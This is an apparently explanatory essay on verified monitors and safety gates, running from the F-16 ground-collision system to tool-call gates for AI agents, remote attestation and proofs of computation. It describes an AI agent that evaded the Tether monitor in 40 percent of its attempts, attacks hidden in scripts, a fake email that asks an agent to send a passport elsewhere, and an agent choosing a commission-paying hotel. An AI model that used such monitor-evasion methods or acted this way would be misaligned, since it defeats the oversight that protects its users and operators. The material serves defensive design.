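VeriPhy's trusted base includes about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers, the software that solves the arithmetic, and the drivers for the sensor and motors. The faulty controller must also be unable to write to the monitor's memory. Most of this is software that engineers can inspect or verify further, as Cai and colleagues did when they replaced Linux's experimental proof checker, but fixing the laser's blind spots requires a better laser.

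The guarantee also depends on which monitor detects a problem. If the controller makes a bad decision, VeriPhy switches to a fallback that it has proved safe. If the physical world stops matching the model, for instance when an obstacle rushes towards the robot, VeriPhy reports the violation and hands over to unverified recovery code. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that makes the method more robust and extends it to a wider range of models. But any fallback must still be physically able to avoid the harm.

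### Controllers that learn

Monitoring is especially useful for a controller that learns, because nobody knows in advance what it will do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions and increasingly chooses those that earn the most reward. Without protection, a car trained this way might have to hit several obstacles before learning to avoid them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a "shield" that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from before each decision. On a dry road, the shield for the example car would list both accelerating and braking at 50 metres from the obstacle, but only braking at 42. The shield doesn't depend on what the learner has learned, so it protects the car even on the first attempt.

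Most methods of this kind work only in environments that change in separate steps and are known in advance, according to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Fulton and Platzer's method, which restricts the learner with ModelPlex monitors, also works for continuous motion. Their proof covers every disturbance the model allows, not only the likely ones. This matters on a long drive, where a gust of wind with a probability of 5 percent may well occur at some point.

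When the observations stop fitting the model, the guarantee no longer holds. A refined version of the method then rewards the learner for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements. In experiments, this quickly brought the learner back to conditions that the model described. This is a sensible response when no available action has been proved safe, but the learner could still cause an accident on the way back.

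Fulton and Platzer also describe a method in which the controller must satisfy the monitors of every model that observations haven't ruled out. The example car could have one model for dry roads and another for wet ones. Until it had braked hard enough to rule out the wet-road model, it would need a gap of 83.6 metres before accelerating. Afterwards, 42.8 metres would be enough. The car wouldn't always have to drive as if the road were wet, but the method works only if one of the models is right. It also fails if rain begins after the wet-road model is ruled out, unless the controller rechecks rejected models.

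All these methods have trouble with cameras. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* calls it a major drawback that existing methods learn only from hand-made descriptions of the world, such as a list of positions and speeds. The car's formula needs the distance to the obstacle, but a camera supplies millions of pixels, so a neural network usually has to find the obstacle and estimate its distance. If the network mistakes a white lorry for the sky, the monitor calculates as if the road were clear. The proof limits what the learning controller can do wrong, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the vision system, which still has to be tested.

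### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers used monitors with fallbacks before they could derive the monitors from proofs. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better than the simple, trusted controller kept as a backup. A switch hands control to the backup when the complex controller is about to put the machine in a state the backup couldn't recover from. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the switch. Monitors for AI agents likewise use a simple component to limit a more capable one.

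The switch is the hardest part to get right. In the example, the simple controller only has to brake, which is easy to program, but the switch has to apply the 42.8-metre rule. If its designers forgot the distance the car covers between checks and used 40.8 metres, the car could hit the obstacle even on a dry road. According to Mitsch and Platzer, ModelPlex can supply the switching condition for an arrangement like Simplex, together with a proof that the condition is correct.

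In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers it. It appeals to aircraft makers because the alternative is to verify every part of a complex controller to the level DO-178C requires for critical software, but the fallback has to keep the aircraft flying.

### The Air Force's ground-collision system

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used an automatic fallback on its F-16 fighters, where the complex controller is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented, and fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

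The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an aircraft when a crash is imminent. It locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains. At the last instant it levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

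Earlier systems only sounded a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, point out that an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. False alarms also make pilots distrust the system. Auto GCAS removes the need for a response, but an unnecessary 5 g climb during combat is much worse than an unnecessary warning.

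Its designers therefore ranked avoiding harm to the pilot or the aircraft first, avoiding interference with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. Lyons and colleagues describe how the designers decided when the system should intervene. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The system may act only once pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature, and it must act while a recovery can still clear the ground. The designers called the time between these two limits the "nuisance budget".

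This resembles the calculation for the car, where the monitor also waits until the fallback has only just enough room. The car's limit comes from a proof about a model, though, while the published evidence for Auto GCAS comes from flight tests. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported a series of tests with 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Even if every recovery succeeded, the tests would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 500 recoveries fail under similar conditions. But because the tests used a real aircraft and sensors over real mountains, they could reveal mistakes in the terrain map or the flight computer that a proof about a model would have excluded by assumption.

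The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that the system saved two pilots within four months of entering service, one of them during a steep strafing attack. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. The Air Force began using the system on the F-35 in 2019. It is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

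There is less evidence on unwanted activations, and it comes mainly from tests. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that on the last flight of one test programme, an aircraft flew low over Death Valley to see whether the system would intervene needlessly, and an engineer on board saw no unnecessary climbs. One flight can't establish that the rate is low. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions that engineers changed the predicted flight paths and altitude margins after 2010, partly to reduce unwanted activations. Aircraft that often fly near airports are probably a harder case, because their pilots approach the ground on purpose several times a day.

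Unwanted activations affect safety as well as comfort, because F-16 pilots can switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. A more cautious version that should in theory prevent more crashes might prevent fewer if pilots responded by turning it off. People could also turn off a monitor with a flawless proof, such as the one that requires 83.6 metres on a dry road.

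Pilots could also trust the system too much. Their display shows two arrows that move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where Auto GCAS will intervene. The arrows let pilots anticipate the manoeuvre, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might also use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before the system existed. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and cannot check that assumption, so the Air Force would have to check its flight records for changes in how pilots fly.

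## Checking each action of an AI agent

Auto GCAS prevents one kind of accident with one manoeuvre. An AI agent that handles email, payments and code can cause many kinds of harm, and no single manoeuvre prevents them all. But an agent is easier to control than an aircraft in one respect. Its language model only produces text, and an ordinary program has to read that text and carry out the requested action. Each request, known as a tool call, names a tool and its inputs, such as a refund of $80 on a particular order. Engineers can put a gate between the request and the tool. If the gate blocks a refund, the money stays where it is, whereas a car keeps rolling after its software halts.

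Agents are therefore a good test of the first half of premise 4, that a check can be placed where every governed effect must pass through it. Engineers can prove properties of the check's rules, the software that applies them, or each action the agent requests.

### Proofs about the rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gate as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), the gate intercepts every tool call in real time. It blocks all calls by default, and the company running the agent writes rules that permit some of them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gate sits outside the agent because a malicious message can redirect a language model, so nobody should rely on the model to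 enforce its own limits.

Companies write the rules in Cedar, a language that AWS developed for granting permissions. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing about earlier requests, so the gate works quickly and always decides the same request the same way. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may apply a bulk discount only if the customer has Platinum status and the order has at least 50 items, with no limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's status comes from a login token that the language model can't change, but the quantity and product types come from the agent's own request. If the agent left "limited edition" out of its request, the gate would approve the discount, so the discount tool should compare the request with the actual order.

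Cedar's simplicity also lets a solver analyse the rules. A solver is a program that tries to find values that make a formula true, or to prove that none exist. In an AWS example, a company allows a discount on orders of at least 50 units unless they contain a limited edition. It then edits the rule to refuse limited editions only if the order also exceeds 200 units. Because the edit adds a condition, a reader could easily mistake the new rule for a stricter one.

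Let *q* be the quantity, and let L mean that the order contains a limited edition. The new rule permits something that the old rule refused if some order satisfies both of these formulas:

- *q* ≥ 50 and not (L and *q* > 200), which means that the new rule allows the discount;
- not (*q* ≥ 50 and not L), which means that the old rule refuses it.

Since *q* is at least 50, the second formula can be true only if L is true. The first formula then requires *q* to be at most 200. Every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 units is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the new rule is at least as strict, and AWS mentions a 73-unit order. The new rule refuses nothing that the old one allowed, because an order refused only by the new rule would have to both contain a limited edition and not contain one. AWS's analysis tool therefore labels the new rule "more permissive".

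The same tool detects a rule that can never permit anything, such as one that requires a customer to have Gold and Platinum status at once. It also detects rules that conflict. If one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for them, the prohibition wins and the first rule has no effect. AgentCore rejects a set of rules with such an error and describes the problem. These results hold for every possible request, but someone at the company still has to decide whether limited editions should get the discount.

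In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that helps companies write such rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicts between the rules, and staff can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Once staff approve the rules, Greenlight installs them in AgentCore's gate or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that runs an agent in isolation.

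ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports how AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the service. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of its steps, he said, it has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. (If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent.) Garman also said that mathematical logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. That is credible for calls that pass through the gate, but it does little to raise the agent's chance of finishing without a mistake. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day may not break any rule, and if the gate blocks a bad call, the agent still has to find a good one.

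Many useful rules concern a sequence of actions, such as a cap on total spending. Cedar can't express them because it keeps no record of earlier actions. In August 2026 AWS published Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how such a rule can fail when an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the gate allows all three, because the total is still zero when it checks each request. The gate blocks the third if the rule adds up requested transfers instead. Formal analysis would be especially valuable for catching mistakes like this, but Cedar's analysis tools don't support rules about past actions.

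NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts the files and network addresses that an agent can reach, and uses a solver to check whether one policy allows only what another allows. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenShell's analysis, like Cedar's, considers single actions. An agent might be allowed both to copy a confidential file into a report and to upload reports. Each action looks acceptable separately, but together they leak the file.

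### Proofs about the gatekeeping software

A good rule is useless if the gate applies it incorrectly. AWS checks Cedar's decision-making program by running it and a formal specification on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead proves that the software between the AI and its tools obeys the rules.

The proof uses no information about the AI. It represents the AI as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action of the permitted types at each step. The proof must therefore show that the software produces only permitted effects, whatever the AI requests. The paper compares this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if active control fails.

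Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They gave the AI four types of action. Their policy permits it to read files only inside a designated folder, to use only listed tools, and to take no more than a set number of steps. The proof, in a programming language called Dafny that has a built-in verifier, has two parts:

1. A simplified description of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
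2. Whatever step the detailed model of the framework takes in response to an action, the simplified one has a matching step for the same action. If the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

It follows, one step at a time, that the detailed model always obeys the policy. Dafny's compiler then translates the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney gave the Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

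The theorem covers a deployed agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface. If one permitted action is "run any command", the theorem guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney emphasise that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true at the interface, but a more capable AI may be better at exploiting a bug in the operating system underneath, or at doing harm with permitted actions.

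Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. They had the model write the safety property without seeing the code, because otherwise it might merely describe what the code already does. They then checked that the specification was well-formed, that verification failed when they removed the main facts from the proof, and that it also failed when a language model inserted a plausible mistake. All four runs, on two sample agents, passed every check. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's code.

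One safety condition that passed was true whatever the agent did. It came from a run in which Moon and Varshney let the model see the code for comparison. The sample agent looks up documents before answering, and their template for safety properties had no field for its main effects. The model identified the mismatch from the code and left the nearest field unused, so the condition applied to a record that was always empty. A proof about the pain pump would have the same defect if it showed that every dose in the log was within the limit, but nothing ever wrote to the log. When the model couldn't see the code, it used the field to represent the agent's own data, and the condition had some content.

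Moon and Varshney conclude that their checks are necessary but insufficient. They propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something that can actually happen. Anyone who lets AI write specifications should probably adopt this check, since a busy reviewer could easily overlook a condition that can never apply if the verifier has accepted the proof.

### Agents that can run any command

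Coding agents need to run arbitrary commands, so a short list of permitted actions would make them much less useful. A gate can't reliably predict from a command's text what it will do, particularly if the command runs a script. Sistla and colleagues address this problem with Tether, which lets the command run before deciding whether to keep the results:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files and holds back any network requests.
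2. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A monitor written in Lean compares these actions with the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether keeps the changes to the files and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

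Tether also gives each file a sensitivity label, which follows the data when the agent copies it. Suppose an agent uploads a public report to a website, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential list of the company's servers into the report, so the report becomes sensitive. If the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it, whereas a gate without a memory would have to treat the two uploads alike.

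Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in Lean, including that secret data never leaves the local machine and that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The proofs cover any number of actions in any order, but not the translation of system calls into those actions. If Tether failed to recognise some way of copying a secret file, the copy could get the wrong label, and the monitor might then allow it to be uploaded.

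The team tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts against an early version. The team fixed the gaps the agent exposed, including a missing case for hard links, which give one file several names. The agent never succeeded against the third version.

Sistla and colleagues also replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

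| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

When given Tether's policy, the language model interrupted less of the harmless work than Tether did, but it missed 37 attacks. It sometimes allowed connections that the policy prohibited, and it didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

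Unfamiliar attacks would probably be harder to block than Tether's perfect score suggests, because the team refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. The test also included only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require someone to judge content, which no formal monitor can do. An agent might, for example, put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Tether also can't follow what happens inside databases or background processes. It can block them entirely, but that would also stop legitimate work that needs them.

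Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and 7 involved undeclared websites. A cautious administrator might have wanted to block these. Blocking the other 17 was more clearly a mistake. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones. Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents, so it treats them as used.

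Because real attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent would make most of the runs Tether blocks harmless ones. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether caught it, Tether would also block about 47 harmless runs. A person reviewing those 48 runs would find 47 false alarms, and might soon start approving blocked runs without looking.

### A proof for every action

In all these designs, somebody has to write rules for actions before anyone proposes them. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties to a contract instead state what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each tool call will keep it true. The method applies the idea of proof-carrying code to single actions. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and performs the call only if the proof is valid.

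The statement depends on three things. C(*s*) means that the system's state *s* satisfies the contract. D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) is the model of the tool, and means that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, may take the system through state *s′*. View(*s*) is the part of the state that the agent can see. If the agent currently sees *v*, it must prove the following for every state *s* in which the contract is active, View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*) is true:

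∃*s′* D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) and ∀*s′* (D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) → C(*s′*)).

The model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the contract. An outcome includes the states the system passes through during the call. Because some information may be hidden from the agent, the proof must cover every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

The requirement for at least one outcome prevents the Airlock from approving actions that the model doesn't cover. Suppose the model of a payment tool covers only payments in euros, and the agent requests one in dollars. The model admits no outcomes for this request, so the statement "every admitted outcome satisfies the contract" is true, as Moon and Varshney's empty safety condition was. Without the requirement, the Airlock would therefore have to approve the payment.

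Ciliberto and colleagues also use this requirement to impose preconditions. For example, the model of the tool that pays the agent's fee allows no outcome until the job is complete, so the agent can't get a valid proof before then.

### The travel contract

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions:

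- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the fee once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. The hotel ratings come from an AI model with a prompt that both parties approve before signing.

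The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then books another hotel, with a rating of 8, for 900 euros. Later, it receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this, although it isn't designed to recognise commissions or fake emails.

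Now suppose that the agent wants to spend 1,200 euros on the second night, at a hotel with a good enough rating:

1. Before the booking, the agent has committed 900 euros, so the budget condition is satisfied.
2. The tool's model has to include the case where the booking succeeds. The total would then be 900 + 1,200 = 2,100 euros.
3. The contract allows only 2,000, so one of the admitted outcomes violates it.
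4. The statement that the agent must prove is therefore false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of it.

The Airlock would accept a booking for 1,100 euros, which would bring the total to exactly 2,000 and leave no money for the third night. The proof only has to show that an action meets the contract's conditions, so an agent can comply at every step and still fail to arrange the trip. The family would then get back the 300 euros but might have to pay for two nights that it can't use.

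The situation may also change while the agent is writing a proof. Each request therefore includes the number of Airlock control steps for which the proof should remain usable, and the proof must cover every state the system could reach in that time. A slow agent can ask for more steps, but its proof must then cover more possible states.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This theorem has four assumptions:

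- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The tools' models include everything that can really happen during a call.
- The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies its conditions, and preserves them between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

Under the same assumptions, a standard contract like the family's ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts because the initial requirements aren't met, it settles after the agent achieves the goal, or it terminates for a reason stated in the contract.

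These results concern the Airlock's records. To extend them to the outside world, Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the records stay accurate and that the contract's conditions are sufficient for the protection the parties want. For instance, a hotel could charge a fee that the booking tool's model leaves out, and the family would pay more than 2,000 euros while the records showed full compliance.

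The final theorem combines these guarantees and extends them to every possible agent, including a malicious one. It holds only if the agent is isolated, so that it can affect the system only through the calls the Airlock performs. If the contract has a deadline, the theorem also guarantees that settlement or termination begins by then.

None of the assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or competence, so the family doesn't have to trust the agency's AI. The family does have to trust the Airlock and the descriptions of the booking, email and payment tools. Both parties check the Airlock's software by remote attestation before signing.

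Experiments with *MAGS* (2026), another system that checks proofs about an agent's output, provide some evidence of how much can go wrong in a formal description. AI agents produced 100 terminal programs with proofs that Dafny accepted, but only 82 passed an independent security test. The formal description of the terminal didn't cover everything that the test examined. The agents also produced 100 programs for graphics chips and 20 robot controllers, which all passed their independent tests because the formal descriptions included the properties being tested. A proof for each action is therefore only as useful as the model of the tool that the action uses, and a terminal is much harder to model than a booking form.

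### Comparing the designs

| | Proofs about the rules | Proofs about the software | A proof for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the proving | A solver, when someone changes the rules | Developers, with help from AI, before deployment | The agent, before every call |
| Rules it can handle | Conditions on a single request | Lists of permitted actions, step limits, and the movement of sensitive data | Any precise condition on the modelled state |
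| Delay for each action | Usually very short | Considerable when Tether traces a command | The time needed to find and check a proof |
| Useful actions it refuses | Those that the rules don't permit | 4.7 percent of harmless runs in Tether's test | Those for which the agent can't find a proof |
| Evidence so far | A commercial product, with no published figures for harm prevented | Tests of PocketFlow, and replays of recorded runs with Tether | Theorems and a formal development in Lean |

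The main attraction of proving each action is flexibility. A company might enforce a budget of 2,000 euros by limiting the agent to four payments of at most 500 each, but this would block a 900-euro booking. With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent can divide the money in any way that keeps the total within the budget.

However, enforcing the budget doesn't really require a proof from the agent. The gate could add 900 and 1,200 itself, using a Dogwood rule with a running total. Proofs from the agent are more useful when a condition is hard to establish but a proof of it is easy to check. For example, an agent might want to install a program under a contract that forbids the program from ever sending customer data abroad. The gate couldn't settle this with a quick calculation, but it could check a proof.

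The drawback is that the agent must find a proof even for an action that a person can see is harmless. If it fails, it has to choose another action, and nobody has yet published figures on how often this would happen in ordinary office work. AI is rapidly getting better at proving theorems, which should reduce the problem. But that won't help if the tool's model is so conservative that the statement to be proved is false, because then no proof exists.

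Only the gates that apply rules have reached the market, and there is little evidence from their use. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics are among those planning to use Greenlight, according to Help Net Security, but neither has reported results. AWS sells a gate for agents' tool calls but hasn't shown how many harmful actions it stops or how much useful work it blocks.

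### Routes around the gate

None of these gates can stop an agent that goes around it, so Moon and Varshney recommend running their verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox. Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no network connection, except to the company that supplies its language model if the contract permits. They also keep passwords and sensitive documents with the Airlock. The travel agent can ask the Airlock to send the passport, but it never has a copy it could send another way.

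This arrangement is practical for an agent that books hotels or issues refunds, because its job needs only a few tools. So the first half of premise 4 can hold for such an agent if its sandbox is secure.

Checking every action is much harder when an agent can run any command. Tether, the system built by Sistla and colleagues, traces system calls, but programs can also exchange data through shared memory without making those calls, so Tether has to block that channel. It also can't yet read encrypted web traffic in general. Its guarantee depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file system, the network proxy and a translation that Sistla and colleagues tested but didn't prove correct. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of these could get past the monitor even if the proof of its policy is valid.

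## Showing that the checked system is the one running

Anyone may host an Airlock, according to Ciliberto and colleagues, so the family in the travel example may never see the computer that runs theirs. The computer's owner could install an altered version that accepts every proof, and the theorems about the original would still be true. Premise 4 therefore also requires the check to act on the system that is running, and outsiders need some way to find out what software a remote machine has loaded.

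### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed report from hardware that tells a distant party which software is running. Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that a pain pump runs the version covered by the overdose proof:

1. The regulator publishes the hash of the proved program, which changes if the program does. A typical hash has only 256 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same one.
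2. When the pump starts, code built into its chip calculates the hash of the first program before running it. That program does the same for the next, and so on until everything has loaded.
3. The chip keeps the record in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new hash *m* changes the register's value from *r* to H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. Malicious software that loads late can add to the record, but it can't get back to the value that the approved software would have produced.
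4. The hospital sends the pump a random number. The chip signs this number and the register's value with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An old report would contain a different random number, so the pump can't reuse one.
5. The hospital checks the signature, along with a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the key. It then compares the register's value with the one that the proved version should produce.

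The report alone is only evidence, though very recent. It becomes part of a gate if the pump needs something, such as an unlock code, that the hospital's server sends only after a match. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a similar scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched for AI servers in June 2025. A security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate server releases cryptographic keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the scheme as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. A server with altered software would never receive the keys, and whoever holds the keys decides which software is approved.

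### What the report leaves open

An attestation report establishes that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over that program, the measurement in the register doesn't change, because the chip took it when the program loaded. A proof that the program never writes outside its own memory rules out takeovers that depend on such writes.

The measurement can also miss changes to settings. Suppose the pump reads its limit of 10 units an hour from a file that the chip doesn't measure. Someone could raise the limit to 50 without changing the report. The maker could include the file in the measurement, but then every legitimate adjustment would change the hash. With only 20 on/off settings, the hospital would have to recognise more than a million acceptable hashes. It is usually better for the program to reject dangerous settings and for the proof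 to cover every possible file.

The report also doesn't cover the program's inputs. A pump whose clock runs at double speed sends the same report as a healthy one. For AI models that run on a provider's computers, the writer Grace Kind distinguishes four things a customer might want to check: that the model received the input the customer sent, that it ran with the parameters the customer chose, that it was the model the customer requested, and that the customer received the output it generated. A hash of the model file helps only with checking which model ran.

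An attested agent may also call an unattested booking site or database. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest provider could fabricate the results to steer what the agent does next. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) points out that even with honest services, attested software can take a series of actions that nobody authorised. Attestation can show that the gate from the previous section is in place, but the gate still has to block those actions.

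### Operators who want to cheat

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the operator to the chip's maker. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer then relies on the maker's master keys, the software built into the chip and the chip's resistance to leaks. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it offers on its H100 AI chips. Attackers with physical access have already defeated some attestation hardware.

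Attestation is still useful to an operator who wants to show that it is running the checked system, because it guards against remote intruders, careless updates and dishonest suppliers. It is much weaker against an operator who wants to run a different system, because that operator owns the machine and can work on it in private for months. A regulator dealing with such an operator would need guards and inspectors as well as signed reports.

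*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes physical security a prerequisite for this reason. Its design never relies on signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone. Inspectors would check that devices are installed and wired correctly, which is far easier than examining the inside of a chip. Powerful computers could re-run some of the work to check it, but security would depend on a few much simpler devices. The system could use existing AI chips and mostly off-the-shelf parts.

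### From the proof to the chip

Attestation identifies machine code by its hash, but most safety proofs are about source code or a more abstract model. The hash is therefore useful only if somebody has also shown that the proof applies to the machine code.

The seL4 microkernel has one of the most complete chains of proof from specification to compiled code. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. That proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. In 2013 a team removed this assumption for a kernel compiled with gcc, an ordinary compiler, by proving function by function that the compiled code agrees with the C code.

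CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that if a source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code behaves as the source allows. The proof covers every such program, whereas the seL4 team has to repeat its comparison when the kernel changes. But seL4's developers could not simply switch to CompCert and combine the two theorems, because each relies on its own formal description of C. Someone would first have to show that the descriptions agree.

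| Link | How to establish it | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to source code | A proof, as for seL4 | That the specification is right |
| Source code to machine code | A verified compiler such as CompCert, or a proof about the compiled program, as for seL4 | The formal description of the processor's instructions |
| Machine code to the running device | Remote attestation | The chip maker's keys and the code that takes the measurements |
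| Instructions to the physical chip | Testing and inspection | That the chip works as its manual describes |

The last link is the hardest for outsiders to check. seL4's proofs assume that the processor follows its manual, but in 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let programs on many common processors read data they should not have been able to access. The proofs also cover only certain processors and configurations, and leave out some assembly code. A regulator who receives the hash of a seL4 kernel therefore has to ask whether anyone has verified that kernel's configuration.

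### Proving a computation without trusting the hardware

A cryptographic proof of computation lets a provider convince a customer that a particular program produced a particular result, without the customer having to trust the operator's chip or repeat the work. If the proof reveals nothing else about the computation, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Unlike the proofs in earlier sections, a cryptographic proof covers a single run, and a false one has a tiny chance of passing.

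These proofs rely on random checks. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such products in 1977. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a provider claims that the last number is 51. The customer picks a random vector, say (2, 3). Multiplying B by this vector gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the provider's matrix by (2, 3) gives (104, 239) instead, so the claim is false.

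Any vector whose second number isn't zero exposes this error. If the customer chooses each entry at random from *p* possible values in suitable arithmetic, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications, whereas computing the product the standard way takes 125 billion.

Proofs for AI models build on ideas like this one:

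1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights in advance.
2. It runs the model and expresses each step as equations between whole numbers.
3. It derives the "random" choices from hashes of its own earlier messages, so it can't choose convenient ones and the customer doesn't have to be online.
4. The customer checks the resulting proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

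Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system for open models and calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt at cheating.

### What these proofs cost

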